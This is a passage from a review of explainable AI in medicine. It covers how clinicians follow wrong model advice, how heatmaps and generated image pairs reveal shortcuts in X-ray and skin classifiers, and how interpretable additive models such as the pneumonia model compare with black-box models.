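The quality of the explanation mattered little. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations beforehand. Among those they rated poor, text raised lay people's accuracy by about 12 points more than heatmaps did when the model was right. People were presumably responding to the fluent writing, since the reasons were weak. When the model was wrong, the text also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

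### Did the physicians resist errors?

The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses into a text box, which suggested completions from a list of 445 diseases. Each physician had 12 cases, and the model was wrong about two or three of them on average.

The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without help and about 33% of the time with it. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points with predictions alone and by 17.7 points with predictions and text, though chance could explain the difference between the two. When the model was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to the model's errors, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes expertise as a "firewall".

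The accuracy figures can't support this conclusion, because the physicians' accuracy had very little room to fall. If they would have got 11.5% of the misleading cases right on their own, even the worst possible advice could lower their accuracy by only 11.5 points. The lay people started at about 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further. The physicians made about 380 decisions on misleading cases in total, so they would have got perhaps 44 right without advice, spread over four displays.

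Suppose a physician diagnoses eczema, the model predicts psoriasis, and the patient has Lyme disease. If the physician switches to psoriasis, she has followed bad advice, but her score doesn't change because both diagnoses are wrong. To measure resistance to bad advice, the researchers would need to count how often physicians adopted the model's wrong diagnosis.

Xu and colleagues also measure deference directly, but their measure has a similar weakness. They call a participant deferential if she was right only on cases where the model was right. Given an accuracy of 11.5%, a physician who ignored the model would still have roughly a 74% chance of getting all her misleading cases wrong. Most physicians could therefore be labeled deferential without deferring to the model. For a lay person of average accuracy, the chance is only about 9%.

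This also affects the study's conclusion that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. Deferential lay participants started with lower accuracy than the others (65.8% against 72.5%), but the definition partly guarantees this difference, because people who often get cases wrong by themselves are more likely to get both misleading cases wrong.

The comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise protects people, because the students did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the model more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, and more of them met the definition of deferential. Weaker knowledge of dermatology, rather than greater deference, could again explain some of the difference in how many met that definition.

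More encouragingly, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better when they saw written explanations. The correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without any help from the model. The improvement held even when the model was wrong, whereas the other displays made the match worse in those cases. A physician who followed bad advice might therefore at least have had doubts about it.

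### Right and wrong advice on the same X-rays

A randomised experiment with 220 US physicians shows more clearly how wrong advice can affect trained doctors. The group included 132 radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician reviewed eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. The researchers chose at random which cases came with wrong advice, so they could compare answers given with right and wrong advice on the same X-rays.

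The physicians were right 89% of the time when the advice was right and 25% of the time when it was wrong. The experiment had no unaided condition, so it can't show how much of this gap came from good advice helping and how much from bad advice harming. But the physicians plainly did not resist errors the way the dermatology study suggests.

The experiment compared two kinds of explanation. Half the physicians saw boxes drawn around the relevant parts of the X-ray, and the other half saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

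| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes clearly helped when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, physicians did slightly worse with boxes, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment had too few such cases to tell. Physicians also aligned their answers with the advice more quickly when they saw boxes, whether or not the advice was right. The researchers interpret this as physicians relying on the advice without checking it.

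Radiologists made the explanations for this experiment, including those for the wrong diagnoses. Because they tried to imitate a high-performing system, a wrong diagnosis could come with a neat box and few signs of error. A real heatmap might look messier. Still, the pattern resembles the one among lay people, for whom the display that helped most with right advice gave no protection against wrong advice.

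### Accepting wrong advice on COVID-19 patients

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on the COVID-19 study in which clinicians followed 86% of recommendations. Ten doctors at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, each assessed ten past cases. For each case, they saw a prediction of whether the patient needed hospital care, with explanations from SHAP, a small decision tree and an interpretable model.

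The researchers selected the cases so that half of the ten predictions each doctor saw were wrong. The doctors knew that some would be wrong, but not which ones. If they agreed with about 86 of the 100 predictions, they accepted at least about 36 of the 50 wrong ones.

The study's design probably made this result worse. The researchers showed every doctor the five correct predictions first to avoid putting them off the system, but this would also encourage the doctors to trust the sixth. The study also counted a prediction as wrong whenever it differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic. When a doctor agreed with the model that a patient could go home, she may sometimes have been right and the original decision too cautious.

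Agreement was high even though participants saw three explanations at once. The study had no condition without explanations, so it cannot show that the explanations caused the high agreement.

### When the model misses something

Explanations are most useful for safety when a model wrongly reports a finding and the explanation shows that it did so for a bad reason. If the model misses a tumour, there may be no such reason for clinicians to inspect. The heatmap for cancer may be blank, or rescaling may turn weak, meaningless evidence into bright colour somewhere else.

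AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in *Radiology* in which the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also looked less often and for less time. They seem to have searched less carefully because the AI gave no warning.

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Sham-AI Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, found much less harm. They built a sham model to serve as a placebo in a test of detecting brain aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels that can burst. The sham model detected none of the 50 aneurysms in the test, while the standard model detected 96%. The sham model also raised false alarms in about a quarter of the other 250 patients. The 28 radiologists did not know which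 model had processed a scan.

Without help, the radiologists made 823 correct detections out of 1,400, or 59%. After seeing the sham's advice, they changed 44 of those to misses and corrected 7 of their earlier misses, which reduced their sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points. Shi and colleagues conclude that the sham did not compromise performance, because the loss fell within the margin they allowed. But the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 3.8 points, which excludes zero, so there probably was a small loss.

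In this study, radiologists detected 20.7 percentage points more aneurysms with the standard model than with the sham model, and with the sham they did only as well as they did unaided. The study compared different models rather than different explanations. At least one later article on explainable AI wrongly cites it as evidence that radiologists did as well with the sham model's heatmaps as with a good model's.

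Radiologists who resist a model's wrong advice may also resist its correct advice. The standard model detected 96% of the aneurysms, but radiologists using it detected only about 77%, missing many that the model had identified.

### A study in which heatmaps helped

The best evidence for the safety argument comes from mammography. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan. Six breast radiologists read the same 200 examinations alone, with a model's recommendations, and with the recommendations plus Grad-CAM heatmaps, waiting at least a month between readings. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS, so the advice was wrong but believable.

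In half of these altered cases, the radiologists saw the advice before answering. They followed it in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with heatmaps. In the other half, they answered first and then saw the advice. They changed to the wrong answer in 33.9% of cases without heatmaps and 17.2% with heatmaps. The least experienced radiologists benefited most, though there were only two at each level.

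Halving the number of errors would be a major benefit, and the result directly contradicts the trial by Jabbour and colleagues. But some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the heatmaps always came in the last round, when the radiologists had already seen each examination twice and had some experience of the model's bad advice.

The way the researchers created the errors is a bigger problem. They altered the recommendation, but the heatmap presumably still came from the original model, which had not made that error. Suppose the model rated a lump as suspicious and the researchers changed the advice to "probably benign". The heatmap would still mark the lump, pointing towards the right answer. When a real model makes a mistake, the same faulty calculation produces both the prediction and the heatmap, so the heatmap is less likely to reveal the mistake. Jabbour and colleagues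 avoided this problem by training models that were actually biased.

A repeat of the Milan study could randomise the order of the rounds and use the model's own errors. Using its own errors would require more examinations, because a good model makes few mistakes, but it would test the situation hospitals face.

### Answering before seeing the advice

The most common proposal for reducing over-reliance is for clinicians to commit to a judgement before seeing the model's. The idea is that a doctor who has already written down a diagnosis can compare it with the model's advice and needs a reason to change her mind. Xu and colleagues recommend this, as do Pesapane and colleagues, who also want hospitals to record the initial judgement.

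The evidence for having clinicians answer before they see the model's advice is weaker than the recommendations suggest. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to answer before or after seeing the advice. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, for lay people and for physicians. The share of lay people who deferred to the model was an average of 8.4 percentage points higher when the advice came first, but this difference could be due to chance.

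Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. That difference is about four people, because the study divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of display and order, or about 19 in each. The measure also labels many physicians deferential by chance. Both are reasons to doubt Columbia DBMI's claim that the difference reveals a weak point in the physicians' expertise.

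The Milan experiment showed no sign of a large benefit from having radiologists answer before they saw the altered advice. They followed it in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first and 33.9% when they had already answered, though the second figure counts only changes from a correct first answer.

Recording a clinician's first answer also lets a hospital see when the model has changed someone's mind. Xu and colleagues suggest asking for a second human opinion when that happens. In the neurosurgeon study described earlier, predictions changed 44 of 759 answers, 36 of them for the better. A second doctor could have reviewed those 44 cases, about 6% of the total, and might have reversed some of the 8 harmful changes. That doctor would not have seen cases where the first doctor and the model made the same mistake, or where the first doctor wrongly rejected good advice.

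### Explanations for both sides, and training

An ordinary explanation gives only the case for the model's answer. For the harmless mole that the model called melanoma, a second explanation could have described the features that suggested a mole. The reader would then have had to weigh the two instead of relying on one fluent argument.

Xu and colleagues propose something similar for clinicians. When a doctor's first diagnosis differs from the model's, the system could show her similar cases or the features that conflict. MIT IMES describes a related idea, in which the doctor gives a hypothesis and the AI suggests other conditions to consider. These proposals fit the evidence well, because displays that made a one-sided case increased agreement with both right and wrong advice. But the dermatology study didn't test them. A test would need to check whether two-sided explanations also make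 doctors reject good advice, since a doctor who finds both arguments convincing can't judge the advice any better than before.

Teaching people how to read explanations is unlikely to be enough to help them catch a model's mistakes. The doctors in the COVID-19 study first watched a video on the prediction task and how to interpret each explanation, but they still accepted most of the wrong predictions. Xu and colleagues also gave their participants tutorials.

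Pesapane and colleagues recommend a different kind of training, in which radiologists learn how models commonly fail and study cases where people and the AI disagreed. This is more likely to work, because a clinician who knows that a pneumonia model may be responding to age has a reason to question its prediction when the heatmap highlights the bones, while one who knows only that red means "important" does not. Hospitals could test such training by comparing how trained and untrained clinicians respond to a mix of real model errors and correct predictions. They would need to count both the good advice that clinicians reject and the bad advice that they accept, because training that only made clinicians more suspicious would lead them to reject more of both.

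## Do explanations help developers find faults before use?

In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from biased models. A developer has more time than a clinician and can test a suspicion by altering the images and running the model again. Attributions have worked best in this kind of testing, mostly for finding shortcuts.

Networks learn shortcuts because training rewards them for matching the labels, whatever features they use. If images of sick patients differ from the rest in some way that is easier to detect than the disease, a network will tend to learn that difference. New images from the same hospitals usually share that difference, so an ordinary test doesn't expose the problem. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists known examples, including the make of MRI scanner, surgeons' ink on photographs of skin, and the markers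 that show left and right on X-rays.

### A pneumonia model and its hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. They then tested the network on new patients from both places and patients from Indiana.

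| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The model did no better within either of its own hospitals than it did in Indiana, even though its AUC fell from 0.931 on their pooled data to 0.815 in Indiana. The pooled AUC was high because nearly three-quarters of the pairs used to calculate it matched a Mount Sinai patient who had pneumonia with an NIH patient who did not. A model can order those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A developer could therefore have found the problem without any outside data, by calculating the AUC for each hospital separately.

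The team trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. That doesn't prove the pneumonia model used the same information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns against this inference and says that stronger evidence requires changing the cue or breaking its link with the disease.

Zech and colleagues built training sets of equal size from Mount Sinai and NIH patients. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia overall, and only the division of cases between the two hospitals varied. As the link between hospital and disease grew stronger, the model's AUC rose on new patients from those hospitals and fell on patients from Indiana. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 at those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1%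 at NIH, the AUCs were 0.899 and 0.641.

Heatmaps contributed less. In the team's heatmaps for the network that identified hospitals, the strongest colour was often in the corners, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's side. This was a useful clue, but covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough for the network to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

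Another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error in 6,254 images. The researchers found the reason only by looking at the X-rays themselves. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. They had often taken the positive images from one collection and the negative images from another, so a network could tell them apart by any consistent difference between the collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt models of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Their first dataset combined 408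 positive X-rays from journal articles and websites with 112,120 negative ones from NIH.

DeGrave and colleagues report that the models' AUC was 0.992 on new images from the collections used for training, but 0.76 on images from Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on the original collections, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from one region. In both cases, the models lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing.

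The external test showed that something was wrong, but not what caused it. The heatmaps, made with a variant of Integrated Gradients, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left and right markers, arrows on the published images, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm.

DeGrave and colleagues tested whether some of these regions affected the model's predictions. When they moved a marker from a positive X-ray to a negative one, the predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Only 4 of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised it more. They also noticed that shoulders sat higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to 0.8%, which was not enough to change the model's diagnosis. These results from individual images show that the features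 can affect the model's output, but not how often they determine its diagnosis.

External testing can also miss a shortcut that works everywhere. If hospitals generally use portable machines for their sickest patients, a pneumonia model that detects portable X-rays may keep a high AUC wherever a developer tests it. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still detect the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so some of their remaining performance there may also have come from shortcuts. An attribution might reveal such a shortcut if it is visible in a particular part of the image and someone recognises it as a problem.

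### Looking for a shortcut nobody suspects

By 2020, researchers already knew that networks could exploit markers on chest X-rays. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations would help someone who had no suspect in mind. (Julius Adebayo had also led the study that introduced the scrambling test for heatmaps.)

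The team planted shortcuts in the training images so that they knew which fault the explanations should reveal. In one experiment, a network estimated age group from X-rays of children's hands, and the researchers added a hospital tag to every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. Other networks were trained with stripes or a blurred background as the shortcut, and the team repeated the experiments with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images switched more than 85% of them to the linked category, and as normal if it switched less than 10%.

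They then compared heatmaps from four methods, including SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, using the similarity measure SSIM. For the hand X-rays with a tag, the faulty network's heatmaps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marked only the tag, so a developer who suspected the tag could have found support in them. But the normal network's heatmaps for tagged images also scored 0.46 to 0.61, although that network did not use the tag, so she could easily have concluded that a sound model was faulty.

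To imitate a developer who doesn't know about the tag, the researchers compared the two networks' heatmaps on images without one. Similar heatmaps would give her no warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown shortcut, but these particular figures are ambiguous. The similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods, which is weak by the researchers' own scale, so those methods' heatmaps did differ between the networks. A developer would find the difference hard to use, though, because she normally has no sound copy of her model for comparison, and a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

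*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. But it also compares faulty models with sound ones, so the same practical difficulty remains.

The blurred background was harder to find than the tag. None of the four methods reliably showed that a network relied on it, even when the researchers knew what they were looking for.

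Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for a faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, whether or not the researchers had warned people about possible shortcuts. The heatmaps may have made people more cautious, but they did not lead them to reject the model. Only one group rejected it, with a median rating of 2. That group had been warned and used a method that measures a network's response to a concept the user names. About half of the participants had never trained a model, so experienced developers might do better.

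A problematic image feature is easier to find if the developer already suspects it, because she can choose images that contain it and generate a heatmap for the diagnosis it might support. She can also remove the feature and check again. If she doesn't suspect it, she first has to come across an image that contains it. If a tag appears on 2% of X-rays and she inspects 50 at random, there is about a 36% chance that she never sees one. If she does see one, she still has to recognise that the tag matters among everything else the heatmap highlights.

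Software can help by sorting thousands of heatmaps into groups so that a person only has to inspect a few from each. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) warns that the grouping can hide a shortcut that changes position or occurs only in some kinds of image.

### Changing the image until the prediction flips

If a model responds to a shortcut that has no location, such as the colour balance of a photograph, a heatmap has no particular region to mark. In a 2023 preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues from the same Washington laboratory and Stanford used a different kind of explanation to audit five skin-lesion classifiers. Two were smartphone apps already available to consumers.

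For each classifier, the researchers trained a generative model to produce two realistic versions of a photograph, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. They trained the model to change only features that affected the classifier's output. Two dermatologists then examined thousands of these images without knowing which classifier they were made for. They chose the version in each pair that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.

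The most common difference between the paired images was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. The pairs also differed in the texture, hair and pinkness of the surrounding skin. To test the effect of pinkness, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of 20,260 photographs. As the image pairs had suggested, pinker images lowered one classifier's malignancy score by up to 0.17 and raised another's, so a change of lighting could alter a patient's result.

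This audit provides more information than a heatmap because it describes what changed as well as where, and the dermatologists did not need to list possible faults beforehand. They could still overlook a pattern that people can't interpret. The generator can also change several things at once. Some malignant versions had darker skin all over, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the classifier was responding to skin tone or to lighting. Either would be a serious fault, but a developer would need to know which one to fix. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a similar approach at Google, with a panel from several disciplines interpreting the images.

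### Audits of newer X-ray models

Newer models trained on much larger collections still show signs of shortcuts. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, tested four chest X-ray models, including two foundation models (models trained on broad data for many tasks). They used an image generator to add one finding, such as a lung mass, to X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal. In all four models, this also changed the predicted probabilities of other findings. For example, adding fluid in the lungs affected the prediction of a hernia.

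Flaws in the image generator weaken some of these results. Two radiology readers judged 93% of its images realistic, but they saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images for most of the other findings. A model that reported an enlarged heart on those images may have been right. The effect on hernia predictions is harder to explain this way.

Cooke and colleagues then trained a new model on real and altered X-rays together. It had a higher AUC than a comparable model trained only on real X-rays, including for five of six findings at outside hospitals. However, it tended to underestimate a second finding when one was already present, probably because each altered image had only one added finding.

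Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) revisited the problem of chest drains in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. An earlier network for detecting collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text, had an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

The smaller gap is weak evidence that MedCLIP ignores drains. The drain group included patients with and without a collapsed lung, but they all had drains, so a drain couldn't help a model tell them apart. A model that relied on drains could therefore score about the same in the groups with and without drains. A more revealing test would compare patients who have a collapsed lung and no drain with patients who have a drain and no collapsed lung, because a model that relied on drains would tend to rank these pairs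 the wrong way round. The labels would also need checking, because Pedersen and colleagues looked at five of the images and found that three had a drain despite the label "no drain".

### A workable order for testing

A developer can find some shortcuts before she trains a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors for differences in sharpness and contrast. They found both in COVIDx, an open collection of COVID-19 X-rays, and neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Once she has a model, she could test it in this order:

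1. Run it on patients from outside hospitals, and calculate the AUC for each hospital separately.
2. Compare subgroups, such as patients with and without drains, and include cases in which the suspected shortcut and the disease do not occur together. Check a sample of the labels by eye.
3. Use attributions to suggest suspects, starting with the model's errors and any subgroup in which it did badly. Add generated image pairs if the fault might be something without a location, such as lighting.
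4. Add or remove each suspect while keeping the rest of the image the same, and compare the effect with that of equally large changes elsewhere. Do this on many images.

DeGrave and colleagues would audit a model before testing it at several hospitals, because such testing is slow and expensive. That makes sense when outside data are hard to get. For chest X-rays, however, public collections make a first external test easy, and a large drop in performance makes searching for shortcuts worthwhile. Even a small drop doesn't justify skipping the later steps, since some shortcuts work at every hospital.

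If the developer confirms a shortcut, the first fix to try is usually better data. The COVID-19 researchers told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative images. The developer then has to repeat the tests on the retrained model, because it may rely on shoulder position once it can no longer use the markers.

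## Would an interpretable model or another kind of explanation work better?

Finding a single shortcut in a black-box model can take heatmaps, altered images and data from several hospitals. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should instead build an interpretable model when decisions have serious consequences. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2019, and critics of post-hoc explanation still rely on it.

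### Is a partial explanation necessarily wrong?

Rudin argues that if an explanation always matched a black-box model, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about some patients. If it matches the model 90% of the time, a doctor can't tell whether her patient is among the other 10%. Even an explanation that predicts the same outputs may use different factors. For example, a model might predict reoffending from age and criminal record without using race, but an explanation could reproduce most of its predictions from race because the three are correlated. Rudin would call such explanations "summaries of predictions".

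This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the whole model. A narrower explanation can be true but incomplete. In the earlier oxygen example, it is exactly true that correcting the ventilator setting would lower the model's predicted risk from 11% to 4%, although this doesn't explain how the model uses other factors. Developers have also found unreliable explanations useful. Heatmaps led DeGrave and colleagues to suspect that COVID-19 detectors were using the markers on X-rays, and they confirmed it by moving the markers.

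Unlike a developer, a clinician can't check an explanation by rerunning the model on altered images between patients. Clinicians also rely on imperfect laboratory tests, but researchers have measured how often those tests are wrong, and hardly anyone has done the same for the explanations shown to clinicians. Rudin's argument is therefore strong for explanations that clinicians can't check and weak for those that developers use as starting points for further tests.

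Clinicians can also see what a readable model leaves out. Asthma had little influence on Prescience's predictions because the hospitals' records captured it poorly. An anaesthetist using a points score could see that asthma wasn't among the items and adjust her estimate. With a black box, she would not know how much asthma had already affected the prediction. Grote (2023) also favours readable models on practical grounds. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, he argues that opacity makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients and to combine its predictions with a clinician's judgement.

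### A sum of curves

The leading readable model for patient records is the generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per factor:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{k} f_j(x_j)$$

Here *p* is the predicted risk, *b* is a starting value, *k* is the number of factors, and *f<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>j</sub>)* is the height of the curve for factor *j* at the patient's value. The left side is the log-odds. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A curve can bend, so the predicted risk can rise at both low and high potassium levels.

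In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues built an interpretable model to predict death from pneumonia. Its age curve runs from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those aged 85 or over. Leaving interactions aside, that difference of 0.60 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8. The software fits the curves with boosted trees, as XGBoost would, but each tree uses only one factor, so all the trees for age add up to a single curve that a doctor can look at.

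Some factors matter more in combination, so the model can also include a few pairs, each shown as a coloured grid. The pneumonia model has 46 single factors and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

If an additive model has no terms for pairs of factors, the usual version of SHAP gives each factor a share equal to the height of its curve at the patient's value, minus the curve's average height in the reference group. A list of all the shares then shows the model's whole calculation in log-odds, so the explanation is faithful to the model.

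### What the pneumonia model learned about asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients who were safe to treat at home. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another system in the project, which learned readable rules, had learned one that associated asthma with a lower risk of death.

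The pattern was real because hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have taken away the care that was keeping them alive.

The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct how it handled asthma, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting, so they chose logistic regression despite its lower AUC.

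Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. Their additive model again associated asthma with a lower risk of death. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more intensive care. In a talk summarised in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says the old neural network had probably learned about chest pain and heart disease too, but nobody had noticed because the rule-based system had no rules about them.

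This is a strong point in favour of readable models, because the curves revealed faults that nobody was looking for. Heatmaps were of little use for finding such faults in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. However, people are likely to question a curve only if it looks wrong. If a disease greatly raises the risk of death but hospitals treat it well, its curve might be only slightly too low, and a doctor could easily accept it.

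Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unedited model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen under usual care. The model needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

### What an edit can and cannot fix

Because the model is a sum, a developer can change one curve without changing the others. She can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk.

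*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes software that lets doctors edit a model's curves with a mouse. One physician on the team edited a model trained on 26,564 children to predict which of them received treatment for sepsis. The model's risk curve for temperature peaked near 96°F (35.6°C), although there is no physiological reason for the risk to be higher there than at 95°F. It also dipped between 103°F and 104°F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician, who thought removing unpredictable behaviors made a model "deeply safer," smoothed out the peak and flattened the dip, worried that a very sick child might fail to trigger an alarm.

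Editing a model can't add information that its data lack. Setting the asthma term to zero means that asthma makes no difference to the predicted risk, but Caruana and colleagues say that asthmatic patients are at much higher risk without hospital care. Anyone redrawing the curve has to use other evidence to set its height, because the records contain few asthmatic patients who went without that care.

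Correlated factors also make the asthma term hard to correct. The pneumonia model includes wheezing and chronic lung disease, whose curves may have absorbed part of the benefit of intensive care. Setting the asthma term to zero leaves that part in place, and removing asthma and retraining the model may shift even more of the benefit to those curves. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that adding a suitable factor closely correlated with asthma and retraining would probably make asthma itself raise the predicted risk. That factor might be a record of how intensively each patient was treated. But a doctor deciding whether to admit someone doesn't yet have that information, so she would have to ask for the predicted risk without intensive care.

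The usual accuracy tests are also a poor guide to whether an edit is right. The test patients received the same care as the training patients, so a medically sensible edit can lower the AUC. An edit can also affect some groups more than others. For example, a change to the curve for the oldest patients affects more women than men, because women live longer. The software by Wang and colleagues shows such effects as the doctor edits the model, but the doctor still has to decide whether they are acceptable.

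### How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

Caruana and colleagues compared additive models with black-box models on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The AUCs were:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
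| Random forest (many averaged trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs was the best or practically equal to the best on both tasks. *GAM Changer* (2021) found a similar result for pneumonia, with an AUC of 0.853 for an additive model and 0.850 for XGBoost. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) says the current version, the explainable boosting machine, is about as accurate as XGBoost and random forests, but it cites earlier work for this.

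Rudin argues that such small differences are normal when the data consist of meaningful factors. Developers who can understand their model may also make it more accurate, because they can spot and correct errors in the data. When predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, Rudin found that the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while correcting and reprocessing the data made a significant difference.

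Simpler kinds of readable model can lose much more predictive performance. Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, trained transformers on six tabular datasets, extracted rules from the networks' internal numbers, and translated them into short rules about measured factors. For heart disease, the translation reduced the average AUC from 0.98 to 0.72, but the dataset had only 303 patients, about 60 of them in the test set. On three diabetes datasets, the translated rules had AUCs 0.17 to 0.23 higher than the original rules. A rule with two conditions is also far cruder than a sum of 46 curves, so the heart disease result doesn't show how much AUC an additive model would have lost.

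Live monitoring may be a harder case for interpretable models. Prescience's boosted trees clearly outperformed a linear model at predicting low oxygen in the next five minutes. A model that fits a curve to each input might have closed some of that gap, but Prescience used 3,905 inputs, and nobody could read that many curves.

### When a readable model misleads

The number of factors is a problem even for smaller models. Caruana and colleagues had room to print only 28 of the pneumonia model's 56 terms. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) warns that too many curves could overwhelm a doctor. If software shows her only the five largest terms for each patient, she again sees a short list that leaves out most of the model, although every number on it is correct.

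Correlated factors can make individual curves misleading. For the finger and ear sensors that always agree, an additive model might add 3 to the log-odds for a low finger reading and subtract 2 for a low ear reading. Low readings always occur together and add a net 1, so the predictions are fine. But a doctor who looked only at the ear sensor's curve would wrongly conclude that a low reading protects the patient, even though the curve accurately shows what the model computes.

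Curves also reflect hospital practices and record-keeping. In the pneumonia data, a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, usually meant that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. The model associated a missing test with lower risk, presumably because doctors don't order it for patients who look well. Caruana advises suspicion of any jump at a round number, because such jumps are almost always due to human behaviour or policy. Treating each curve as a fact about the body is the same mistake as treating a SHAP list as a list of causes.

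### Explaining a diagnosis in a dermatologist's terms

Additive models don't work on raw images, because a nodule can appear anywhere and the curve for any single pixel has no useful meaning. A concept-based model instead detects features that doctors have names for, then predicts the diagnosis from them.

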